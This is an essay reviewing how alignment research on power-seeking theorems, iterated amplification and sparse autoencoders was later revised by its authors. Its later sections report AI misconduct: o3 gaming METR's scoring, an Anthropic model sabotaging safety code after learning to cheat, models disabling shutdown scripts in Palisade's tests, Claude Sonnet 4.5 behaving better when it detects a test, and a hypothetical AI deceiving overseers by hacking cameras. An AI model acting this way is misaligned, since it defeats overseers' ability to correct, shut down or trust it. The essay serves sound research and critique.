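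In 2023, Krakovna and János Kramár published a follow-up about trained agents. When Turner criticized it, Krakovna agreed that reward functions are not the best way to describe an agent's possible goals, and said she had taken that approach from his paper. She added that the result was about standard reinforcement learning and wasn't meant to apply to large language models.

Her point about persuasion is probably right, but that persuasive power came to bother Turner. In the 2024 memo he worried that activists and lobbyists were asking Washington for policies based on unsound arguments. A proof at a prestigious conference can get a skeptical researcher to take a question seriously, but it can also mislead a congressional aide who reads the title and assumes somebody has shown what future AI will do.

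### Thorstad's three challenges

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed recent attack on the theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026). A version of the paper was already circulating in 2024. His main formal target is the 2021 theorem, because most later power-seeking theorems build on it.

Thorstad argues that people who fear an AI takeover need a much stronger claim than they usually defend. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power might be useful to an AI without the AI being willing to disempower humanity to get it. People who fear catastrophe therefore have to show that a wide range of AIs would probably pursue power to that extreme. He gives three reasons why he thinks the theorem doesn't show this.

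The first objection is that the theorem, which is about avoiding shutdown, explains why people might struggle to stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why the AI would try. The theorem uses "power" to mean only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an AI could want that in order to help humanity or save the whales. The objection is correct, and Turner and colleagues had conceded a good part of it by presenting the link to resource grabbing as a conjecture.

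Thorstad's second challenge is that the danger looks too easy to fix. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the AI does things like counting sheep. The AI can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the AI could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions. In the hallway example, if Dreamland had 97 states and the lobby had three rooms, going to Dreamland would be optimal for 97% of reward functions.

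A defender of the theorem could accept this, along with the implication that we can make an AI safe by giving it a place to count sheep. Or the defender could reply that a sensible AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are basically the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but points out that accepting it means no longer counting states, and the theorem's conclusion about shutdown depends on that count.

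I think the best reply is to say more about what the AI wants. An AI that wants to make paperclips doesn't care which sheep it is counting, since there are no paperclips anywhere in Dreamland. It would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it would avoid shutdown. But this reply assumes that the AI's goals concern the outside world, and the theorem was supposed to work without any assumption about its goals. Thorstad concludes more broadly that arguments for power-seeking need such assumptions, and Dreamland illustrates why.

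Thorstad's last challenge is that reshuffled goals are weak evidence about actual agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he gives these outcomes values of 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. But nothing about his upbringing made the swapped values likely, so his honesty isn't a matter of luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reshufflings in which he is a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. He expects a superintelligent AI with reasonable training to be at least as reliable as he is.

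This is close to Turner's own argument about the network that learned to add. Both think counting possibilities is a bad way to predict what a learning process will produce. But Thorstad never mentions Turner's notice, and he describes the 2021 paper as one of the most recent power-seeking theorems. His bibliography includes the sequel, with its footnote about reward. It also includes a 2020 book chapter by a different Turner about merging with AI, which he lists as a follow-up theorem.

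None of this weakens Thorstad's objections. Other people still use the theorem, so it is worth refuting, and he is arguing against a published text, not Turner's current opinions. But a reader could easily conclude that the theorem's lead author still defends it as a reason to fear AI. Thorstad also does not use Turner's best argument. He observes that the model leaves out training, while Turner explains what training does with a reward and why that breaks the connection between reward functions and goals.

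The warning's location partly explains the omission. It is on a blog post, while philosophers cite the conference paper, whose official version was finalized in 2021. Turner has written that he later added disclaimers about reward to the paper as well, but readers of the conference proceedings won't see them.

### Another route to the same idea

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, defends part of the claim without using reward functions. He objects that the existing theorems assume too much about what agents want and what situations they face. His agents move through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and care only about which final outcome they reach. They maximize expected utility, meaning they score each outcome, weight the scores by probability and choose the option with the highest total.

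On this account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes. Tarsney imagines drawing the agent's scores for the outcomes at random, with no bias toward any of them. If one branch of the tree offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that branch expands the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk to get there. Staying alive usually counts as such an expansion, because a living agent can nearly always get the results of being dead by doing nothing.

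Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. For such choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

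We can't say which option is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers A, which guarantees it a score of 1, over B, which gives it 5/6. But if the agent wants only one particular outcome, it prefers B, because it scores 1/2 there and 1/3 under A.

The exception is an agent with a real chance at absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would be in the best possible position to achieve any goal, so most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless the attempt required great sacrifice or they were already doing well. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about a superhuman AI that could plausibly take over than about one with many rivals of similar strength.

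Even absolute power needn't reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so meek that each would go along with anything the others suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, which is presumably what people worry about with AI.

Tarsney discusses the 2021 theorem and an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, but not Turner's notice. The omission hardly matters for his argument, which begins with an agent's final goals and so avoids the mistake about reward. Turner's complaint about counting would still apply to anyone who used the result to forecast what real AIs will do, but Tarsney doesn't use it that way. He says he has given no argument that real AIs' goals will be anything like random.

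### Does Turner's reason still hold?

Turner makes two claims about reward that are easy to confuse. The first is that training a network with a reward doesn't automatically make that reward the network's goal. The second, from the 2024 memo, is that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize its reward. Later evidence has supported the first claim better than the second.

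In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that recent models were cheating on its tests in sophisticated ways. When asked to write a faster program, OpenAI's o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, it consistently said no. A model that understands the task but pursues the score anyway looks a lot like the reward seeker that Turner said nobody had built.

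Turner anticipates another explanation in his memo. He discusses an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but instead went around in circles collecting points. Training had directly rewarded it for circling, so it didn't need any concept of reward. Similarly, o3 may have learned particular ways of cheating because they worked during training. This explanation gets less convincing as models find new tricks in unfamiliar settings, but it is hard to rule out from behavior alone.

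An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 gives better support to Turner's basic point. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. When they repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. The same rewards produced very different models, as one would expect if reward shapes a network without supplying its goals.

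The evidence on shutdown is similarly mixed. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models, including o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance vanished in their tests when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. When Palisade then tested more models and wordings, clearer instructions often helped, but some models continued to interfere.

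The simplest explanation is that these models had been given a task and couldn't complete it while switched off, which is Omohundro's old argument on a very small scale. They probably weren't protecting a reward function. The task explanation also fits Turner's continuing view that the theorems are informative about agents that make decisions based on outcomes they care about. One of his main worries was that people would turn AIs into agents and assign them large projects. The memo's reassuring conclusions exclude systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. Companies now routinely train systems this way, so those conclusions cover much less of the field than they did in 2024.

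Thorstad's optimism about language models has a related weakness. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as evidence that such models understand what people mean and won't pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the consequences. The METR result shows that a model can know what people want and still do something else. Cheating on a programming test is still far from disempowering humanity, though, and Thorstad is right that somebody has to argue for the steps in between.

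In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized the assumption that AIs single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, because his company's researchers had found models to be much more psychologically complicated. One reader objected that power is useful for most goals, however complicated models are. Amodei and the reader can both be right. The theorems describe well how the usefulness of power depends on goals and environments. Whether a particular model acts on that usefulness seems to depend on things the theorems leave out, such as how its developers trained it and, in Palisade's tests, how clearly someone told it to let itself be shut down.

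## Iterated amplification: a proposal its author left without withdrawing

Turner's old post has a notice at the top with his current view of it, but Paul Christiano's work on iterated amplification has none. Christiano spent several years on the scheme, partly at OpenAI, and by the end of 2021 he was working on a different problem. He never withdrew the proposal, and his fullest account of how his views changed is in a reply to a forum comment.

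### How the scheme works

To train a model, developers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A computer can check who won a game of Go, and a person can check whether a photo shows a cat. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks that neither can easily check, such as choosing between two designs for a transit system. One person can't think through everything that matters, and seeing how each system performs would take about ten years. Developers could train on something easier to measure, like user ratings, but a capable AI might learn to get high ratings by manipulating users.

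Iterated amplification trains a model by repeating two steps. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the same final answer without the person or the copies. The new model then replaces the old one for the next round. The standard summary is Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018).

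Suppose a city has to choose between two tram networks, A and B. At first the model can answer only narrow questions.

1. In the first round, someone asks a person which network costs less to build. The person asks the copies what similar lines cost, how long each network is, and whether anything about the route is unusual. They answer that similar lines cost €50 million per kilometre, that A is 20 km long and B is 16 km, and that 4 km of B must go underground at triple the cost. The person works out that A costs €1,000 million and B costs €1,200 million. A new model trains on many worked answers like this one, about costs, delays and passenger numbers, until it can answer such questions in one step.
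2. In the second round, the question is which network is better. The person asks copies of the new model about usefulness, total cost and risks. They answer that B would carry 30,000 more passengers a day, costs €200 million more, and might open a year late because of the tunnel. The person decides that the extra passengers are worth it. The next model trains on answers like that.

The second answer involves a value judgment as well as facts. Nobody writes down what makes a transit system good, so the model has to learn this from how people combine the answers. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a model would learn what people want while it learned to be competent.

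The person and the copies together are always a little more capable than the model they are training, so each round can improve the model. If every question splits into three, an answer draws on nine narrow questions after two rounds and about 3.5 billion after twenty. Christiano called the idealized limit HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can ask other people questions, they can ask more people, and so on without end. A perfectly trained model would answer as this whole tree of people would, but the actual model wouldn't contain a tree and might reach its answers in a completely different way.

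### Can people solve problems in pieces?

The 2018 paper tested the training procedure on five artificial tasks. One task is like working out where a card ends up after a machine shuffles 64 cards in the same way 20 times. The model can ask where the card is after 10 shuffles, and then where a card starting from that position would be after 10 more. The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

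But in these experiments a short program, rather than a person, split the tasks. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that their results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

Ought, a nonprofit with Christiano on its board, used people to test what its staff called *factored cognition*, the idea that people can solve a hard problem in small pieces even if nobody working on a piece sees the whole. In late 2018, it had groups of seven to ten people answer reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam (Ought, 2018). Each person saw a small part of the work and usually had 90 seconds for it. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few of them in their one-hour sessions. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy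 nor surprisingly hard".

That autumn Ought also ran a relay, which Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Programmers worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes each, then handed their notes and code to a stranger. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. On one puzzle, a chain of 41 people made substantial progress, but someone introduced a mistake in one line of code and nobody found it in time. The result is better than it sounds, because 15 of the puzzles never had more than five people working on them in a row, and some of the volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles alone with unlimited time.

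By 2019 Ought had switched from solving problems in pieces to checking answers in pieces, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a setup in which a judge had to say what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a new judge had to decide which expert had answered each one honestly, perhaps by asking more questions. One of these trees of questions ran for over two months and involved 22 people without reaching a verdict.

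Ought (2020) then ran a simpler experiment. Experts made 49 claims about film reviews, 25 of them false, and supported them with short arguments and quotations. Other experts added quotations that undermined the arguments. Each participant saw one step of an argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed. With the best settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, it accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true. But it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Overall, it judged 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 51% if it had rejected them all. With two other settings the researchers reported, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

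Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described them as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, but the clues were scattered, and the expert arguing against the claim couldn't fit them into a short quotation.

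None of this rules out iterated amplification. Splitting can be inefficient because the trained model learns to answer without it. Christiano and colleagues argued that if ten copies together do even 10% better than one, the next model has something to learn. But the experiments do show that mistakes are a serious problem. If an answer depends on three smaller answers that are each right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time, and the next model learns from the result. Ought's remedy was to give the same piece to several people and combine their answers, which helps with slips but not when everyone working on a piece lacks the same clue.

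### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky wrote a detailed criticism in 2018, while Christiano was still working on the scheme, and Christiano answered it point by point.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of good parts needn't be good. He imagined an enormous bureaucracy of kind people who each work for one day on a small piece of a plan. Together they might design something using mathematics that none of them understands. None of them could tell whether the design was dangerous, so their kindness wouldn't make it safer. If the people have to understand everything, he didn't see how they could get much beyond what one person can learn in a day.

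Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming good parts make a good whole. He thought AI systems become dangerous because something in them is searching hard for ways to achieve the wrong goal. He wanted to start with weak systems that don't do this, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing such a search, and repeat. He agreed that the scheme would fail if they couldn't be combined this way. He thought the disagreement was mostly about how far people can split up their thinking, and he hoped experiments would settle it.

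Yudkowsky also worried about distillation. A perfect imitation of a good person would be as good as the person, but an AI capable of perfect imitation would have to be at least as capable as that person, and probably much more so. Developers would therefore need a safe and very powerful AI before they could begin. A rough imitation might do something harmful that no inspector could detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic. He planned to have a more capable overseer, made up of a person and many copies of the previous model, examine both the new model's answers and how it reached them. He also wanted separate methods for finding rare but disastrous failures. He thought his approach was probably doomed if either part turned out to be impossible. Yudkowsky remained unconvinced but recommended that people give Christiano as much money as he could use.

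### What Christiano said in 2021

Christiano's main concern became the overseer's ability to find out what a model knows. In *My research methodology* (March 2021), he explained that he looks for training methods that would be safe in the worst case. He thinks of a method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deliberately deceives people. If he can, he looks for a better method, even if the story is unlikely to come true. He gives iterated amplification as one example of a method that fails this test.

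In the story, an AI trains on a huge amount of video to predict what cameras will show. It develops a detailed understanding of the world, including things off camera, such as what code a nearby computer is running. The AI then finds a plan that ends with someone hacking the cameras so that everything looks wonderful. A person with many helpers ought to be able to notice this, but the helpers see the same reassuring video as the person. They can't reproduce the AI's understanding, because training found it through a search too large to split into pieces. Refusing to use that understanding would be safer, but less careful competitors would get ahead.

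That December, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners want it to tell them if someone has swapped the diamond for a fake that looks the same on camera. They considered using amplification to train assistants who would help people understand whatever the AI understands. Even assuming this worked as well as it possibly could, they found a way for it to fail. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. People with only enough resources to train the first would be relying on knowledge that no assistant could explain to them.

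According to the report, Christiano chose this problem because he had studied the obstacles to amplification and similar proposals and thought the most severe were those that remain "even in this optimistic case". The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he had founded that year, recommended the report as the clearest way to understand its work. Christiano therefore announced what he was now doing and gave a reason that bears directly on iterated amplification, but he didn't present it as a verdict on the old scheme.

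In the comments on the March post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that people had raised similar objections years earlier and asked Christiano what had changed. Christiano answered that until mid-2017 he had thought something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018, months before the October paper, he thought it needed "more fundamental extra ingredients". The paper argues that the scheme can probably handle complicated real tasks, which is compatible with his doubt, since an AI could do those tasks well and still know things it doesn't report.

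In the same reply, Christiano denied that he was returning to theory "because I now believe the algorithms aren't ready". He had paused his theoretical work to help get practical work started, and was now resuming it for several reasons. Wei Dai reminded him that in 2020 Christiano had denied becoming more pessimistic about iterated amplification. Christiano answered that the 2020 post had mainly clarified problems he had already written about. He also saw no clear distinction between making big changes to a method and inventing a new one.

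Christiano lowered his support for iterated amplification by saying that it needed more than he had once thought, and then he worked on what was missing. He never called it wrong, irrelevant or out of date in any of these statements. He left quietly, but more openly than is usual, because he published his objection. He has since moved further away. His nonprofit turned to mathematical methods for explaining what neural networks do, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

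How much his objection matters to other people depends on what they want from the scheme. Christiano wanted a method that works however capable AI becomes and whatever it learns. He said his OpenAI colleague Geoffrey Irving had never been as worried about these problems, partly because Irving wanted a method that worked well enough in practice. Someone with Irving's aim can accept everything Christiano wrote in 2021 and still have a good reason to develop amplification.

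### The scheme in later work

Researchers still treated the scheme as an active approach in 2020, when Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* included several proposals based on it. One trains a model to imitate a person helped by copies of the model, and has that person and the copies inspect the model during training. The survey was a fair picture of the field at the time, and most of it doesn't depend on what Christiano works on now because it describes each proposal on its own terms.

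Reference pages have aged less well. In September 2025, LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in July 2020, still described the scheme in the present tense as an approach "spearheaded by Paul Christiano". Its description of the method is still right, so the only risk is that a reader overestimates his current interest. As of February 2025, a separate wiki's *Iterated amplification* wrongly called the scheme the agenda that Christiano "works on", when he had been in his government job for most of a year. Introductory courses have also assigned readings on the scheme.

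Parts of the scheme have also spread into ordinary machine learning. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training language models with rewards they give themselves, cites the 2018 paper and shares its aim of training a model without a supply of correct answers. However, self-reward leaves out the person who supplies the values in Christiano's scheme, which hardly matters for arithmetic puzzles but matters a great deal for choosing a tram network.

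AI companies have adopted the amplification step without the distillation step. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research tool in which one model splits up a question and gives the parts to several others. The tool did about 90% better than a single model on the company's own test, while using far more computation. This is good evidence that copies can do better together than one can alone, an assumption Ought had struggled to test. It isn't evidence about safety, because Anthropic measured how well the system did research.

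Christiano's departure is irrelevant to most of this work, such as a company splitting up a literature search, because his objection concerns models that know things their overseers can't find out. Researchers who want to use amplification to supervise a superhuman AI do have to answer that objection.

### What a notice would have added

Turner's notice gives a date, a verdict, a reason and something better to read. The same information about iterated amplification is split between a comment thread under a post about research methods and a few paragraphs in a very long report on another subject. Christiano neither still believes in the scheme nor found that it didn't work, but a reader who misses those sources could easily assume one or the other.

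The same thing happened with the evidence. Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) announced the film-review results in a forum post. In the only comment on the post, Wei Dai later asked whether this was Ought's final update, since Ought had promised further experiments and he could find none. He also asked what that implied about the whole approach. Ought hadn't abandoned the idea, and in 2022 it published a tutorial on splitting up tasks among language models. But someone who saw only the lack of further updates could easily have concluded that the experiments with people had gone badly.

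A careless notice can also mislead people. Neel Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* lists iterated amplification first among the plans for building safe AI, and Nanda has marked the whole document "extremely out of date". Readers can see from the label that the document isn't a current survey, but they can't see which parts have dated. They could reasonably but wrongly infer that researchers have refuted amplification.

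Christiano could have written an accurate two-sentence notice saying that iterated amplification probably isn't enough by itself, because a model may know things that no team of helpers can work out, but that it may still be useful as part of a solution. He had less occasion to write one than Turner, who came to think that his theorems rested on a specific mistake about reward and could say so on a particular day. Christiano's confidence fell gradually over several years, while he kept trying to repair the scheme.

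## Interpretability: an outdated problem list and the method that overtook it

Neel Nanda marked his overview of alignment plans as out of date. He put a more helpful notice on his list of research problems for newcomers to interpretability, naming a method the list had left out, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Eight months later, his team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with SAEs and turned to other work. Nanda could disown his own list, but many other people had helped develop SAEs, and some of them still think the method is worth using.

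### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some of these are the outputs of single units called neurons. In October 2023, Anthropic (2023) explained why trying to understand a model by working out what each neuron responds to, the obvious approach, often fails. Many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

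The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different pattern across many neurons for each concept. A tiny model with two neurons could represent three topics as arrows pointing as far apart as possible, with (1, 0) for law, (−0.5, 0.87) for cooking and (−0.5, −0.87) for football. A text about cooking might produce the activations (−1, 1.73), which is twice the cooking arrow. Neither neuron stands for cooking, and the first one responds to all three topics.

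An SAE tries to recover the arrows from the activations:

1. It takes in a list of activations, *x*.
2. Its encoder gives a score to each of a large number of candidate features. Most scores are zero.
3. Its decoder multiplies each feature's arrow by its score and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction, *x̂*.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (the sum of the scores) as small as possible.

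The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most scores to zero, and λ sets its strength. The penalty matters because the same activations can have many explanations. The three arrows in the example add up to zero, so 2 × cooking gives the same activations as 1 × law + 3 × cooking + 1 × football. The penalty is 2λ for the first explanation and 5λ for the second, so training favors the one with a single topic.

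Real SAEs are much bigger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for one layer of a small Google model, or 32 for every number in the activations. SAEs are trained without labels, so the features have no names. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what it represents.

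A linear probe is much simpler. A researcher chooses a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of −0.5 and 0.87, the cooking text above scores 2, while equally strong texts about law or football score −1. The probe can only find a concept that somebody already thought of and has examples for, whereas an SAE needs no labels and may find something nobody expected.

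### Two hundred problems for beginners

Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, much as a programmer might work out how software works without its source code. He wrote the list mainly for newcomers and graded the problems by difficulty. A beginner with some preparation might finish a problem graded A in a few days to two weeks, while a problem graded D was ambitious but only a rough idea.

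One problem was to work out how a small model adds five-digit numbers. Another was to reverse-engineer a single understandable neuron in a one-layer language model, which, as far as Nanda knew, nobody had done. Jay Bailey listed all the problems in a spreadsheet where people could sign up and find collaborators.

The list had a category on superposition, the difficulty that SAEs are supposed to solve. But the papers that first showed SAEs working on language models came out in 2023, after Nanda had written the list.

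On 19 July 2024 he added a notice at the top calling the list "fairly out of date". He hoped it was still useful for historical reasons, but wrote, "I no longer recommend it as a reliable source of problems worth working on". He noted that it lacked SAEs, for example, which he considered one of the more interesting areas at the time. He hoped to write a second version one day.

This is the clearest case so far of an author calling their own work out of date. Nanda's list also claimed that the field was young and full of easy discoveries. Unlike Turner's theorems, which will always be correct, that claim stops being true as people make the discoveries. Nanda didn't say that any of the problems rested on a mistake, and a student who worked out how a model adds numbers would still learn a lot.

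Six months after Nanda's notice, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and many others including Nanda, partly replaced the old list. It discusses SAEs, including their weaknesses, but the notice doesn't direct readers to it.

### The test on harmful requests

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admitted that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The team had been trying to improve SAEs' scores on reconstructing activations, without knowing whether better reconstruction made SAEs more useful. He wrote the notice praising SAEs in July 2024, before he had most of his evidence about them.

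The team then looked for a practical task, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, reported trying to detect whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful, even in kinds of prompts the detector hadn't seen in training. They chose this task partly because they expected SAEs to do well at it. A probe can pick up on accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, and they thought a detector that used only a few meaningful features would be less likely to.

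The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, such as asking it to play a character in a story. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used other tricks. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for checking on similar prompts, and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. All the detectors used activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

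The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fit them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

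They also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts its score fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

This experiment alone wouldn't have made Smith and colleagues change direction, but other researchers were getting similar results. Nanda and four co-authors presented a broader study of probing at ICML 2025. Across many datasets, detectors built from SAE features rarely beat ordinary ones, and did so mainly when many of the training labels were wrong. Other groups had disappointing results using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The DeepMind team therefore made basic research on SAEs a lower priority and guessed that the field had put too much into them. It also said that it wasn't committing to giving up on SAEs and that others should still work on them.

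Nanda was right that the list was outdated, but the example in his notice was also outdated within eight months. A reader in April 2025 could have taken the notice as advice to join a line of research that Nanda's own team was leaving.

### Giving up on complete reverse-engineering

At the beginning of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision, which he once shared, is probably dead. The team now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a version it can measure in today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

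Its main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behavior in alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on one pair of prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you're talking to a real user". They subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the tests, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this single pair of prompts, though in 2024 the DeepMind team would have predicted that they would make such work easier.

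The announcement lists likely objections, including "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" The team answers "Maybe?" and concedes that in a strictly technical sense it is. SAEs leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and making them bigger hasn't solved this. Modern models also write out long chains of reasoning and use other software, which makes their behavior harder to trace. But the team couldn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, and thought some researchers should keep working on it.

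The first commenter was skeptical because they thought that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted the uses of their theories, especially if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. The post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* followed within a week. The commenter is probably right about Newton and Darwin, and the team agreed that undirected research sometimes produces the biggest breakthroughs. But this is a weak defense of the SAE research of early 2024, because the team had spent those months trying to raise a score, which is neither open-ended research nor a practical test.

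Three weeks after the announcement, the same team released a large new collection of SAEs, described in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The collection covers every layer of ten models, and its largest SAEs have about a million features. The team acknowledged that it had lowered the priority of basic SAE research but hoped others would find the collection useful. A training program for newcomers planned to teach with it. In the accompanying paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they were responding to "a surge of recent work using SAEs" and were encouraged by what people had done with an earlier collection.

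This is less inconsistent than it looks. Part of the team's complaint was that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify the resources the field was putting into them, and training them takes far more compute than training a probe. If DeepMind trains them once and releases the results, a student can look up a feature with almost no compute. SAEs can therefore be worth using for an afternoon even if developing them is a poor use of a research team's time.

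### Detection and discovery

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the test on harmful requests was badly chosen, because SAEs are for people who don't yet know what they are looking for. Someone with thousands of labeled examples of a concept doesn't need tens of thousands of unlabeled features. Nanda now mostly agrees. In his talk he called SAEs "actually pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses, but said they do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows the concept.

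The harmful-request experiment itself provides an example of this. When the researchers looked at which SAE features best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They realized that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training the final probe, which would otherwise probably have relied on them. The SAE therefore helped improve the probe that outperformed it. However, the ICML study found similar flaws without an SAE, by running a probe over ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

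A better example comes from a project on why models make things up. The researchers came across features that were active when the model had learned facts about the person or thing it was reading about, and others that were active when it hadn't. By changing these features, they could get the model to invent an answer instead of responding that it didn't know, or to respond that it didn't know the answers to simple questions.

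SAEs have also helped in a game in which one group trains a model to have a secret goal and other groups try to find it. Google DeepMind counts this as a success but points out that the players could search the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. The players therefore found the goal partly by searching text, and the same methods might not work on a model whose goal nobody had planted.

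SAEs sometimes outperform other methods at detection. An Anthropic team found them slightly better at spotting biology-related misuse, where the clues may be scattered through a prompt. Another group found them better at recognizing personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

The objection to the test is fair, but easier to make with hindsight. DeepMind's researchers had chosen a task they expected SAEs to be good at. After seeing the results, they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Generating hypotheses well, as the defense says SAEs do, is useful but much less than researchers had hoped for. They had hoped SAEs would reveal the true concepts a network uses, which would have made nearly everything else in interpretability easier.

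### Are the features real?

Even as a source of hypotheses, SAEs are useful only if they usually find something that is really in the model. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and produced each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, setting each to look for the correct number of features.

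When every feature was equally common, TopK, a type that keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. In a more realistic version, with some features far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which many researchers would consider a fairly good reconstruction.

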